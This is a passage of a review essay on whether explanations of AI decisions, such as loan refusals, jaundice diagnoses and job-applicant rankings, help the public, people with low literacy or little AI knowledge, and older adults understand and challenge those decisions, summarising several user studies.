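The list may also have helped by placing the £280,000 income beside the average for past applicants, £43,166, where it was hard to miss. The other explanations left income out because the algorithm hadn't used it, so participants had to remember it from the profile and notice that the explanation omitted it. This could account for part of the gap between the list and the other explanations, but not for the extra harm from the rule.

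Even with the list, only about half of the participants challenged the refusal of the £280,000 earner, and 61% of those chose the intended reason. This means about 31% of the list group did both, compared with about 16% of the feature group. These figures may be low partly because some participants disagreed with the researchers about which refusals were wrong. The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if their own model predicted that the applicant would keep up with payments. A participant could understand the case and still think that a late payment and a nearly full credit card justified a refusal.

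#### Feeling surer and judging worse

People who learned how the algorithm weighed the facts were more likely to think they had enough information and to feel they could disagree with a decision they thought was wrong. But on average they judged the decisions less accurately. Belton and colleagues suggest that the explanations let participants work out how the lender had reached its decision, and that this made them feel able to assess it. For example, a customer could understand how one debt collection account led to a refusal and be satisfied, without asking whether that account should outweigh a salary of £180,000.

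The confidence question was about disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". Someone can be willing to argue with a bank but fail to notice when its decision is wrong. A bank that surveyed its customers would therefore get better ratings for the fuller explanations, even though customers would leave more of its mistakes unchallenged.

The quiz results were mixed. Explanations that ranked the facts raised the share of people who knew which fact mattered most from 67% to about 85%. But fewer than half of any group chose the right description of the algorithm's role, which was that it compares applicants with similar people and flags the risky ones for a person to review. Every message had explained that the tool helped staff find risky applications and did not refuse anyone by itself. One of the wrong options also mentioned a review by a person, so some participants may have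 understood that part and missed the comparison.

The group with the rule did worst on this question, at about 34%. When a rule ends with an instruction to reject the application, it looks as if a machine decides alone. A customer who wrongly thinks no human was involved may not realise she could ring an officer, or may claim a legal right that covers only fully automated decisions.

#### What the experiment leaves open

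Every participant received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four is better than none. Belton and colleagues considered including a group without an explanation, but decided that asking people to judge a decision with no information about it would reveal little. But that comparison is the one that matters to a bank that currently sends refusals without an explanation.

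The overall scores also depend on how many of the decisions were wrong, which here was three out of five. A participant who accepted the credit card and challenged all four refusals without reading the explanations would have scored 80%, better than the average for three of the four groups. Participants clearly didn't do this, since nearly all of them accepted the correct refusal. But the differences between the explanations would be much smaller for a lender whose refusals were mostly right.

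Participants also had an advantage over real customers, who don't receive a page of true facts about themselves alongside the lender's message. To check an entry about a debt collection account, a customer might have to find old letters or order a credit report.

The effects of the explanations were similar across age groups and for men and women. People aged 18 to 24 judged 77% of decisions correctly, the lowest share of any age group. In the regression tables in the FCA annex, the over-75s were about 18 points more confident than the youngest group, but the researchers warn against interpreting the age figures, which they included only to make the main results more precise. The dataset that Belton and colleagues published contains nothing on education, numeracy or disability, so nobody can use it to find out whether the rule did more harm to people who struggle with numbers. The rule used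 "greater than 0.5" to mean "one or more", which is an odd wording for those people.

### What people read into an explanation

The FCA's participants sometimes trusted logic that they should have questioned. An earlier study looked at a different problem, which is that people draw conclusions an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in the UK, also recruited through Prolific, four explanations of systems that predict the risk of disease:

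- a bar chart of how heavily the system relied on each health measurement overall
- a map of how one person's prediction would change if two of their measurements changed
- a counterfactual explanation in words
- the complete model, as a diagram or an equation

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement as true or false. The other sounded relevant, but the right answer was "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart showed only how much each measurement mattered, so participants could tell which one the system relied on most, but not whether a higher insulin level would raise or lower the predicted risk.

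When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, accuracy was 85% with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the complete model. When it did not, the highest accuracy was 39%, with the counterfactual. The map and the bar chart were the easiest to understand but among the most misleading. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight, although it was the right answer four times.

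The 53% for the counterfactual is a poor result for the explanation that the EU's highest court suggested for credit decisions. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed evenly among the three options, only about 30% knew it. But participants tended to avoid "cannot infer", and if they guessed only between "true" and "false", the share who knew falls to 6%. Neither figure is a firm estimate, since people also make mistakes without guessing. Participants also rated the counterfactual harder to understand than the map or the bar chart, and the least detailed of the four. The setting may have contributed to these results, since someone who has just been refused a loan might take more interest in what would have changed the result than someone reading about a stranger's blood tests.

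When the explanation contained the answer, participants who were right felt surer than those who were wrong. On statements that the explanation left open, participants who saw the bar chart or the complete model were more confident if they invented an answer than if they realised that they couldn't know. An American applicant whose refusal letter gives "length of residence" as the reason is in the same position as the people with the bar chart. She knows what counted, and Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that she may fill in the rest herself and feel sure about it.

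The study also recorded education on a five-level scale, from not finishing high school to a postgraduate degree. Each step up was associated with a score about a third of a point higher out of eight. Only four of the 200 participants had not finished high school, so this trend mainly reflects differences among people who had. The nearest thing to a numeracy test was a short quiz on reading graphs. People who did better on it scored slightly worse on the statements that the explanations gave enough information to judge, which is hard to explain and may be due to chance.

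### When explanations helped

Explanations have improved people's decisions in several experiments, often because they led people to follow an AI system that was right. Cau and Spano had participants act as lenders and found that counterfactual explanations raised accuracy, even though participants found them less understandable. Participants relied on the AI more and used less mental effort when its prediction was correct. Feature explanations did not improve on the other kinds of AI help.

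Other researchers have found the same condition. Cau and Spano describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people predicted strangers' incomes. Explanations that showed similar past cases made them more accurate than people working without AI, but only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, feature explanations seemed to make people rely on it too much. In Buçinca and colleagues' study of nutrition decisions, AI predictions improved people's answers with or without an explanation. A loan officer can benefit from an explanation that makes good advice more persuasive, but these gains don't carry over to a customer who was refused by mistake, because she needs an explanation that helps her doubt the decision.

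Knowledge of the subject helped too. According to Cau and Spano, Wang and Yin tested several kinds of explanation for predictions of whether offenders would commit another crime. Explanations of how much each fact contributed worked well for people who already knew something about the task. Most loan applicants know their own finances but little about how lenders assess risk, so they are better placed to catch a wrong income than to judge whether a single late payment should count so heavily. The FCA's participants showed the same pattern, with more than nine in ten in every group catching the wrong data.

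The most encouraging results for affected people come from explanations that let them explore. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues of a university admissions algorithm, in which interactive explanations improved measured understanding. Explanations that showed how the algorithm worked also improved it, although the people who received them didn't feel that they understood any better. In another study they cite, by Bove and colleagues, people who saw several counterfactuals understood more and were more satisfied. Several examples may keep a reader from assuming that there is only one way to get approved. The bank could add to the refused loan applicant's letter that a smaller loan would also have been approved, but this would make the letter longer. An interactive tool would require her to go online and work out what to try.

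The experiments therefore give no simple answer to whether explanations help. Cau and Spano, reviewing earlier work in 2025, found that researchers still disagreed about whether feature explanations, the kind they have tested most, make people more accurate or less likely to follow bad advice. They disagree partly because they measure different things. An explanation can teach people which fact mattered most, as the FCA's feature explanation did, and still make them less able to see that the decision was wrong.

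### Who took part in the tests

These results come mostly from people who read well and use computers easily. The reviews of this research describe participants' countries and professions in some detail but hardly mention literacy or cognitive disability.

In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) examined 206 studies from 2012 to 2022 in which people responded to AI explanations. Almost half (99) didn't report which country or region their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 tested only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and nine tested only people from elsewhere. The United States appeared in 53 studies, compared with 13 for the United Kingdom. In 75 of the 107, the researchers drew at least one conclusion about "users", "people" or "humans" in general, and 63 of those 75 had tested only Western participants.

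Sixty of the 206 studies recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and 19 used Prolific. Peters and Carman recommend Prolific over Mechanical Turk because it offers more diverse participants and better data. Switching to Prolific would bring in people from more countries, but they would still need to be able to find, read and complete an online questionnaire. Peters and Carman mention that researchers may need conventional recruitment to reach people without computers. About 45% of the studies already recruited conventionally, but they didn't necessarily include people who read badly.

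Peixoto and colleagues reviewed 79 studies from 2019 to 2024 and checked whether they included disabled participants. Of these, 33 tested the general public or other non-experts, 29 tested professionals such as radiologists and fraud analysts, and 17 tested both. Only three discussed accessibility, mainly colours that colour-blind people can tell apart. One study included participants who reported a visual impairment, and none reported including people with any other disability.

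Disabled people may still have taken part in these studies. The FCA's 8,860 participants almost certainly included people with dyslexia or ADHD, but the researchers didn't publish any record of them. Peixoto and colleagues also searched for the technical vocabulary of explainable AI, so they may have missed work by disability researchers who use other words. But a study that doesn't identify its disabled participants can't show how well they understood the explanations.

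Researchers tested SHAP in 33 of the review's 79 studies and LIME in 30. Both techniques calculate how much each fact contributed to a prediction, and researchers usually present the results as charts. Counterfactuals, which are much closer to something a bank could put in a letter, appeared in nine studies at most.

#### How an online panel screens out poor readers

People who join a panel such as Prolific have to hear about it, register on a website and read descriptions of studies. They then read a consent form and a page of instructions before they reach the explanation being tested. People with low literacy, and people with dementia or an intellectual disability who have no one to help them, are likely to drop out at one of these steps or never start. The few who get through are probably unusual for their group.

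Researchers then filter the panel to get careful answers. Xuan and colleagues accepted only people whose earlier work on the site had an approval rate of at least 95%. They also set three attention checks and excluded anyone who failed two. One check asked which piece of information a user had given to the system, with insulin, air pollution, smoking and vitamin supplements as the options. The answer was on the same page. The researchers meant to catch people who weren't paying attention, but someone who reads slowly or loses their place could also fail. Only one of 201 people failed, which suggests that most people who would find such a question difficult were already missing from the panel.

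An invented example shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose a quarter of adults are poor readers, and 20% of them understand a bank's letter, compared with 80% of other adults. The true average is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 80% = 65%. If only 2% of an online panel are poor readers, the panel's average is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 80%, or about 79%. A bank that relied on the panel would think four in five customers understood its letter, when only about two in three did, and only one in five among poor readers. Recruiting 8,860 people instead of 200 would make the panel's estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

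The panel's results may even put the explanations in the wrong order for people who read poorly. The FCA's participants did best overall with the list of data, which was the longest table in four of the five messages. The applicant's income was in the fifth of its six rows. Someone who reads slowly might give up before reaching it, and do better with a one-row feature explanation. The decision rule, which did the most harm in the experiment, might help someone who can't weigh six facts at once, or they might not understand the "0.5". To find out, researchers would have to recruit poor readers in person and offer to read the messages aloud.

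## Do they help people with little schooling or little knowledge of AI?

A study in Uttar Pradesh, one of India's poorest states, seems to be the closest anyone has come to such a test. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) had 35 community health workers try a mock AI app in person at rural health centres. All of the workers struggled to understand the app's explanations, but they still wanted it to include explanations.

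### A jaundice app in rural India

The workers were women with a few weeks of medical training who visit families at home and provide basic care. They had done the job for 14 years on average, and most had never heard of AI. Each photographed a life-size baby doll that the researchers had coloured yellow. The app then displayed a diagnosis of moderate or severe jaundice, which the researchers had chosen in advance without using AI.

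The app showed two feature explanations, simplified versions of LIME and SHAP. Jaundice turns the skin yellow, and in severe cases the yellowing reaches the hands and feet. The explanation therefore highlighted the hands and feet for a "severe" result, and the shoulders, arms, torso and legs for a "moderate" one. A colour bar beside the picture showed which colour meant "more important". The researchers translated the text into Hindi and dropped the usual red after local staff warned that health workers associate it with danger.

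The highlighting showed which parts of the body the app had relied on, but the workers thought it meant those parts had jaundice. They all knew that jaundice affects the whole body, but when they looked at the picture they said that some parts had more of it than others. A loan applicant could make a similar mistake by taking "Your balance counted most against you" to mean that her balance is the worst thing about her finances.

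Yellow was a poor highlight colour for a disease that turns people yellow, and the layout also confused workers. One explanation had a separate picture for each level of severity, to show the evidence for the result the app gave and for the ones it rejected. Several workers read these pictures as a story. One described a baby who fell ill, improved with medicine and then relapsed.

The researchers kept revising the explanations during the study, first trying pink and then replacing colours with circles, squares and written labels. With some help, a few workers came close to the intended meaning, and one explained that the circled parts were "playing a larger role in telling that the baby has jaundice". Another thought the stomach mattered most because it had the biggest circle. Okolo and colleagues later call the improvement from removing colour drastic, but they report in their results that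 only a few workers benefited. Only one of the 35 could use the colour bar, and most ignored the written labels until a researcher asked them to read the text.

#### A machine that can't be wrong

The workers treated the app's prediction as final. They compared the app to a thermometer, which gives a reading without reasons, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong". When an explanation conflicted with what they knew about jaundice, they doubted their own knowledge.

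*It cannot do all of my work* (Okolo, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) found similar trust among 21 health workers in the same region. The workers watched a video about an app that diagnoses pneumonia, and the video mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes. Many still assumed that the machine knew better than they did. They also expected to notice its mistakes, and planned to correct them by repeating the scan until it gave the diagnosis they believed was right. This check is crude, but it uses the worker's own judgement and needs no explanation. Someone refused a loan can't check the decision this way. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a paper on AI role-play training for Indian health workers, treats deference to incorrect output as a risk designers must plan for.

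#### Why they wanted explanations anyway

The workers hoped that explanations would teach them more about jaundice and help parents take a diagnosis seriously. One wanted the explanations removed unless the workers could understand them. Others preferred explanations that would name the symptoms behind the result instead of highlighting parts of a picture. The workers could then have checked the baby for those symptoms and described them to the parents.

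Okolo and Lin (2024), in *You can't build what you don't understand*, interviewed people who build AI systems in the Global South and found that many left explanations out, partly because they thought users with little knowledge of AI would get less from them. The jaundice study partly supports that view, since the explanations it tested did mislead people. But the workers' requests suggest that developers could offer better explanations instead of none.

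This was mainly a test of unfamiliarity with AI. Fifteen of the women had finished high school and seven had degrees, while the other 13 had finished only middle school. The researchers did not test the women's reading or report results by schooling. They also did not score the workers' answers or compare them with a group that saw no explanation. The workers were in the professional's position, judging someone else's baby. Unlike most people who open a letter from a bank, they had long experience of the subject and a researcher in the room to help.

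### What 410 HR managers understood

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, scored people's understanding and compared the scores across levels of AI literacy. They showed 410 human resources (HR) managers in Germany a dashboard, based on a real product, that ranks job applicants. The dashboard gave the top applicant an A without explaining why, even though applicants further down had a much better skill match.

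Every manager first judged the dashboard without an explanation. The researchers then randomly assigned each manager a version with a feature explanation, a counterfactual or a criteria explanation. For both versions, the managers answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". Someone who guessed every time would average 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67 correct answers.

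The table gives the average number of correct answers without and then with the explanation. Bold marks the changes that were statistically significant.

| Self-rated AI literacy | Feature explanation | Counterfactual | Criteria explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (91 managers) | 2.70 → 2.48 | **2.93 → 2.36** | **2.73 → 2.17** |
| Medium (185 managers) | 2.75 → 2.95 | 2.59 → 2.32 | **2.68 → 2.20** |
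| High (134 managers) | **1.98 → 3.35** | 2.29 → 2.55 | **2.48 → 2.04** |

The drops in the top row are larger than they look. After a correction that assumes guesses were spread evenly across the options, managers in the low group knew roughly half as many answers after seeing either explanation as they did before. The number fell from about 1.9 of five to about 1.0 with the counterfactual, and from about 1.6 to 0.8 with the criteria explanation.

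Criteria explanations lowered the scores at every level of AI literacy, but managers with medium or high AI literacy rated the dashboard as more helpful and trustworthy with any of the three explanations. People in the FCA experiment similarly felt more confident while judging worse. Ratings from managers with low AI literacy rose by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. The explanations may have confused these managers without impressing them much, although the study could have missed a real rise because the group was so small.

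Kalff and Simbeck suggest that counterfactuals, which the EU's highest court proposed for explaining credit decisions, are demanding because they make people reason about something that isn't true. Cau and Spano's participants also found them less understandable. But the HR managers had to apply a counterfactual to a stranger while using a crowded screen. A single sentence about the reader's own money, such as "With $14,000 in your account, you would have got the loan", may well be easier to understand.

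#### How far to trust the HR results

The managers rated their own AI literacy on 15 items such as "I can explain how machine learning works at a general level". Before seeing any explanation, all three groups with low self-rated literacy scored better than all three groups with high self-rated literacy, so the scale may have measured confidence more than knowledge. Modest people may also have been more willing to choose "you can't tell", which was probably often the right answer because the dashboard explained so little.

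No group judged the plain dashboard twice, so tiredness could explain some of the decline. The correct answers may also have changed between the two versions. One statement was "The data foundation is known", and an explanation could turn that from false to true.

The low group had only about 30 managers for each explanation. Drops as large as theirs with counterfactuals and criteria explanations would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold for a finding, but the researchers made nine such comparisons, and a strict correction would lower the threshold to about 0.6%. Neither drop in the low group would meet that threshold, though the medium group's drop with criteria explanations would. The experiment also does not show that feature explanations are safer for people with low AI literacy, because their scores fell with those too and the researchers did not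 test whether that fall was smaller than the others.

The group with the best result in the table, a rise from 1.98 to 3.35, started unusually low. Its first score was barely above guessing and well below those of the other two groups with high AI literacy, and Kalff and Simbeck suspect a bias. If it had started at about 2.4 like the others, the rise would have been about 1.0 instead of 1.4. That would still be a large improvement, but because this group had high AI literacy, it is little evidence that explanations help people who know nothing about AI.

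HR managers also read documents as part of their job. An explanation that confuses some of them will probably also confuse people who read poorly, but the experiment can't show how much.

### What people new to AI prefer and ask

People with low AI literacy may prefer pictures. In *Contextualizing the "Why"* (2024), 49 people compared a new kind of explanation, the Visual Map, with three common ones. Those with low AI literacy liked the Visual Map best and found it the least demanding, while those with high AI literacy had little preference. The researchers reported satisfaction, mental effort and overall opinion, but not whether people understood the map correctly.

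Finding out what people want to know may be more useful. Schmude and colleagues counted the questions their 24 interviewees asked about the Austrian employment system or the health wristband. Ten had left education after secondary school or an apprenticeship, but the results do not separate them from the rest.

- **The system itself (187 questions).** Many of these came from a list of suggested questions that the interviewer handed out halfway through. Without the list, people already asked which facts the employment system used, what mistakes the systems made and what their limits were.
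- **How people would use it (89 questions).** Those discussing the wristband asked practical questions, such as whether they could wear it in the shower. Those discussing the employment system asked how it would affect conversations between jobseekers and their counsellors.
- **The background (69 questions).** People asked why anyone wanted the system, who was responsible for it and what would happen once it was in use.
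- **The data (43 questions).** Some people worried about privacy and misuse.

A feature explanation would show which facts the system used, but not who is responsible or why an institution wants the system. People who saw high risks were especially likely to ask about the intentions behind it. One jobseeker asked whether there was a right of appeal, and several people wanted to know how the system would handle their own case. A refusal letter could answer both questions in a few plain sentences, without explaining any machine learning. It could name a person to ring, for instance.

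Technical words confused people even when they had the right question in front of them. One jobseeker read out a question about the data the system was "trained" on and said, "That's just an input, isn't it?" Replacing "trained" with a simpler word might not have helped, because the idea was also new.

After hearing the answers, nine people were more confident in their decision about adopting the system. Only four thought they understood it better, while six thought they understood it less well. One of the six said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." This may be progress, since people who know they don't understand can ask for help, or the six may simply have been confused. The study had no scored test to distinguish the two.

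Studying an explanation alone and discussing it in a group have different benefits. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave 43 people new to AI 36 short questions and answers about the employment system. Twelve worked alone and the rest worked in groups of three to five. Those who worked alone studied the explanations more closely and did better on the tasks, while the groups built a shared understanding and found arguments for and against using the system. A discussion might therefore help the loan applicant decide whether the bank's rule is fair, but she may need time with the letter, alone or with one support person, to understand the facts.

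### People who can't read the explanation

None of these researchers tested how well people could read. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022) reviewed 58 user studies in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* and wrote, "We did not find studies that targeted low-literate people". A search for later experiments that sort people by a reading test found none, although a more thorough search might. In November 2026, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* reported two studies of written explanations for AI charts. Both samples included highly educated people who used AI often, and the researchers left less educated people to future work.

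There is no direct evidence on whether any AI explanation works for adults below Level 1 on the OECD's literacy scale. Speech and pictures are the obvious alternatives to text, but most of the evidence for them comes from uses other than explaining AI decisions.

#### Speech

The technology for spoken explanations already exists. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes services that let farmers ask for advice by voice in their own language. Software converts the question into text, translates it, and turns the answer back into speech. Many of the services are available through WhatsApp or an app for people with smartphones, and through an ordinary phone line for everyone else. A bank could use the same technology to explain a refusal. But explaining a decision about a farmer is different from giving advice about a crop. The report describes how the services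 work technically and does not test whether farmers understand reasons they hear.

In their review, Haque and colleagues cite one study, by Danry and colleagues, in which spoken explanations from a wearable device made an AI system easier to understand. The review found no studies aimed at people with low literacy, so this is only weak evidence that spoken explanations help them.

Listeners don't have to read a spoken explanation, but they do have to remember it, so a spoken refusal should probably give one reason at a time and let the person replay it. Translation can also cause misunderstandings. In the jaundice study, the closest Hindi word for "prediction" could also mean "prophecy", and one worker took it to mean that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one. Her interpretation happened to be safer than that of colleagues who thought the app was never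 wrong.

#### Pictures

The researchers in the jaundice study chose picture-based explanations partly because earlier research had found that people with low literacy did better with visual interfaces. A visual interface can show someone which button to press, but it is much harder to draw the idea that one fact counted more than another in a calculation. The workers looked for things a picture can show, so they saw sick body parts, several different babies or one baby over time.

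A photograph of a bank card beside "You did not have enough money in your account" might still help someone see what a letter is about. The picture would support the words rather than explain the decision by itself. Researchers would have to test this with people who can't read and ask them to explain the decision in their own words, because people can misread a picture as confidently as they misread a chart.

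### How to say "92% confident"

Confidence scores are difficult for a different reason, because people must understand both a number and the idea that a machine can be more or less sure. One version of the jaundice app displayed "95% confidence", and one worker took this for the baby's temperature. Her reading was sensible, since people in India usually measure body temperature in Fahrenheit and 95 is slightly below normal. She became confused when the next two pictures showed 3% and 2%. The researchers then tried words such as "least confidence", and later made the picture with the highest confidence the largest, but several workers thought the different sizes meant children of different ages.

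Health researchers have spent years testing ways to present probabilities to people with low numeracy. Their studies covered the risks of illness and treatment, so the results can help with how to display an AI's confidence score but not with how to explain what the score means.

#### Frequencies

Their most consistent advice is to replace percentages with frequencies. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, people find "X out of 100 people like you" easier than the equivalent percentage. One advantage of a frequency is that it includes the group it describes, so people don't have to work out what a figure like "92%" is a percentage of.

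When people have to compare two numbers, both should be out of the same total. Suppose 20 out of 800 treated patients die, compared with 10 out of 100 untreated patients. Someone who compares only 20 with 10 will think the treatment is dangerous, although it cuts the death rate from 10% to 2.5%. Psychologists call this mistake denominator neglect. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes research on it by Garcia-Retamero and Galesic in national samples from the United States and Germany. Writing the death rates as "25 out of 1,000" and "100 out of 1,000" makes the benefit much easier to see.

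#### Icon arrays

An icon array is a grid of small figures, often 100, with some in a different colour to show how many people something happens to. It displays the whole group as well as the people affected, which can reduce denominator neglect. The trial results are mixed:

- In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a randomised survey of 858 people, an array of 100 human figures was the format that people most often read correctly. An array of 100 circles came next, followed by words. Most participants reported good health literacy.
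- In *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, researchers tested the numeracy and graph-reading skills of 407 people before assigning a format at random. People understood the two formats equally well. The paper also cites a survey by Durand and colleagues of people on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, who understood bar graphs better.
- In *InformedTogether*, a usability test of a decision aid for people with severe lung disease, patients struggled to interpret an icon array. The researchers suggest that poor labels or weak graph-reading skills may have been to blame.

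The last result suggests that some people can't read such pictures. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* gives the same warning about graphs, though it recommends visual aids for people with low numeracy. In *Graph literacy matters*, people eligible for Medicaid were considerably worse at reading graphs than the general US population, even though many had reported adequate health literacy. So a bank can't identify customers who struggle with graphs by asking whether they have trouble with forms. It would be safer to put the frequency in words first and add a picture only if tests show that it helps.

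According to *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, psychologists distinguish remembering an exact figure, such as 62%, from remembering the gist, such as "higher than average". One clinical study found that people recalled exact figures less well after seeing an icon array but remembered the gist equally well. The refused applicant mainly needs the gist, which is that the system is usually right but sometimes wrong.

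#### Getting the number right

A bank could replace "The system is 92% confident in its prediction about you" with "Out of 100 predictions like this one, about 92 are right and 8 are wrong." The second wording shows the applicant that the system makes mistakes and gives her a reason to wonder whether its prediction about her is wrong.

The bank can write this only if it is true. A system's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, for example if it is right in 92% of the cases it scores at 92%. Many systems are not well calibrated. If the bank checked 1,000 predictions with a score of 92% and found that only 850 were right, it would have to write "85 out of 100". Refusals are especially hard to check, because people who don't get a loan can't show that they would have repaid it.

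Researchers in the jaundice study didn't test frequencies, which might have worked better than "95% confidence". But many of the workers believed that a machine could not be wrong, so "8 are wrong" would have surprised them. For people like them, a plain statement that the system makes mistakes may need to come before any number.

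## Do they help older people?

Older people often ask for explanations, but in the few studies that report results by age, they tended to understand the explanations less well than younger adults did. No experiment seems to have compared how often older people reject wrong AI advice with and without an explanation, so nobody knows whether explanations help them catch the AI's mistakes.

### Ageing and generation

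Even healthy ageing usually brings weaker eyesight, slower thinking and a smaller working memory, which is the ability to hold facts in mind while using them. A 75-year-old loan applicant may therefore need larger print, and she may forget the first condition in a lending rule while she reads the second.

She also belongs to a different generation. She probably left school in the late 1960s, when people often had fewer qualifications than they do today, and she was already in her thirties or forties when computers reached most offices. She may read the bank's letter easily without realising that a lender's software can learn from the records of past customers.

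A bank needs to know whether older customers struggle with explanations because their eyesight and memory have declined or because they are unfamiliar with AI. Future pensioners will have the same declines, so they will still need large print and short messages. The unfamiliarity may fade as people who grew up with AI get old, although they may then struggle with some newer technology.

Studies seldom separate the effects of age and birth year. Most test each person only once, so a gap in understanding between 75-year-olds and 35-year-olds could come from either. Researchers could follow the same people for decades, but AI explanations are too new for that. It would be quicker to measure each participant's working memory, eyesight, schooling and computer use, then check which of them predicts understanding.

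*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, shows how closely lower cognitive test scores and inexperience with AI can go together in older people. The 56 younger participants beat the 74 older ones on every cognitive test except vocabulary, which usually holds up well in old age. The younger group was also more likely to have used a language model (84%, compared with 12% of the older group). If the older group had misunderstood an AI explanation, either difference could have been the reason. The vocabulary result suggests that using shorter words may help older readers less than giving them less to remember.

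### How age affects understanding

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest figures, from a test of 149 people aged 18 to 67. Participants worked with an AI system that flagged toxic online comments. For each comment, a feature explanation highlighted the ten words that counted most and showed their weights in a bar chart. In one comment, a swear word had a weight of 0.83 and no other word had more than 0.03. After checking comments for 20 minutes, participants answered 12 questions about how the system worked, worth a total of 15 points.

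Scores were about 0.065 points lower for each extra year of age. On average, a 60-year-old would therefore score about 2 points less than a 30-year-old, although the data are consistent with a gap of about 1 to 3 points. People one standard deviation older (about 11.5 years) scored about 0.275 standard deviations lower. Age, gender and experience with AI together accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores, so many older participants must have done better than many younger ones.

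Nimmo and colleagues examined eight characteristics, and the only other one that predicted understanding was openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity about new ideas. More open people scored slightly lower (standardised effect −0.19). This result is odd, and the ten-question personality test is known to be less reliable for openness than for other traits, so the finding may not hold up in another study.

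The age result needs some caution too. The quiz included questions about the tool's controls, such as how to add a word or change a weight, so people may have lost some points because the screen was unfamiliar. Experience with AI didn't predict the scores, but participants rated their own experience and nearly all rated it low, so there was little variation to compare. Half of the participants were 36 or younger and nobody was over 67, so the study is better evidence about middle age than about old age.

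Research on disinformation has found similar results. *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection* (Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 344 people that compared a detector without explanations to three versions with them. Older users had more trouble understanding and using the tool. Across all participants, the explanations did not reliably improve trust or ease of use, and sometimes made people less certain and less likely to agree with the system.

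By contrast, the youngest adults made the most mistakes when judging credit card decisions in the British financial regulator's experiment, although the researchers warned against reading much into the age figures. Older people may do better when they can draw on decades of dealing with banks, and worse when they have to learn a new tool. A bank could test this by giving both kinds of task to the same people.

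### What older people want from a home assistant

Most research on explanations for older people is about which ones they like. For *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug* (2026), Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues interviewed 23 people aged 65 to 78 about an imaginary home robot called Rosey. The participants were 11 couples and one woman who took part alone. Twelve of the 23 had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia.

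Each couple chose one routine reminder and one emergency alert from a set of illustrated stories. In every story, Rosey explained why it had spoken, and a researcher read the explanation aloud. The explanations drew on four sources of information described in *Categorizing Sources of Information for Explanations in Conversational AI Systems* (Mathur, Mynatt and Zubatiy, 2024), which followed earlier work with older people and their families. The table paraphrases two sets of explanations.

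| Source | Reminder to stretch | Alert about smoke in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversations | You told me yesterday that you felt sore. | Last week you told me you had left the stove on. |
| Sensors and wearable devices | Your watch shows that you have been sitting for over an hour. | The smoke detector went off and the kitchen is unusually hot. |
| Guesses about activity | You haven't moved around all morning. | You went to the laundry room while food was cooking. |
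| The system's confidence | I'm 85% confident that this is a good time to stretch. | I'm 95% confident that I detected smoke. |

For routine reminders, participants rated explanations based on earlier conversations useful more often than any other kind. They found these explanations warm, and some liked the idea of a machine that would remember things they might forget. In emergencies, they preferred explanations based on sensor readings and wanted the robot to be brief. One man said he would be "pretty mad" if the robot were too sweet while his kitchen might be on fire.

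The explanation participants preferred for emergencies is also the easier one to check. Someone told that the smoke detector went off can listen for it or look in the kitchen. Being told that she left the stove on last week sounds as relevant, but it isn't evidence of smoke today. For routine reminders, participants preferred the explanation that is harder to check against what is happening now. This is harmless for a reminder to stretch, but less so if the robot reminds someone to take a pill she has already taken.

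#### Why they rejected "92% confident"

Confidence scores got the fewest good ratings in both situations. Participants called them confusing, and one woman said, "I want to know based on what." Another thought Rosey sounded overconfident and was assuming she would go along with it. They mainly objected that the number didn't describe anything they could observe about their home or themselves.

A few people, mostly with technical backgrounds or more experience of technology, were less hostile. One man suggested turning the numbers into ranges, with anything above 90% described as very high confidence. Another accepted numbers for questions with a right answer, such as whether he had taken his pill, but still wanted a reason. One woman thought the difference was generational. She said her grandchildren talk to these systems like a friend, while people her age want to know what is going on behind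 them.

The study tested confidence scores in place of reasons, so it doesn't show how older people would respond to a reason followed by a score. An explanation such as "The smoke detector went off, and I'm 95% confident that this is a real fire" might have worked better than either part alone.

Ignoring confidence scores can also be a mistake. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* describes an experiment in which 184 people, not specifically older adults, solved logic puzzles with AI advice. Well-calibrated scores improved their accuracy by 20%, while badly calibrated ones improved it by only 2%. Participants were also more likely to accept wrong advice when the system reported high confidence. An older person who ignores every score avoids being misled by a badly calibrated system but loses useful information from a well-calibrated one, and she can't tell from the score which kind she has.

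#### What the interviews leave out

Mathur and colleagues never gave participants a wrong explanation, so the interviews don't show whether anyone would have noticed one. Some did think about errors unprompted. One man pointed out that his watch often misreads his heart rate when he sweats, and asked about Rosey, "Will she know when she's wrong?" He and his wife wanted the robot to admit that the watch had been unreliable before and to ask how he felt.

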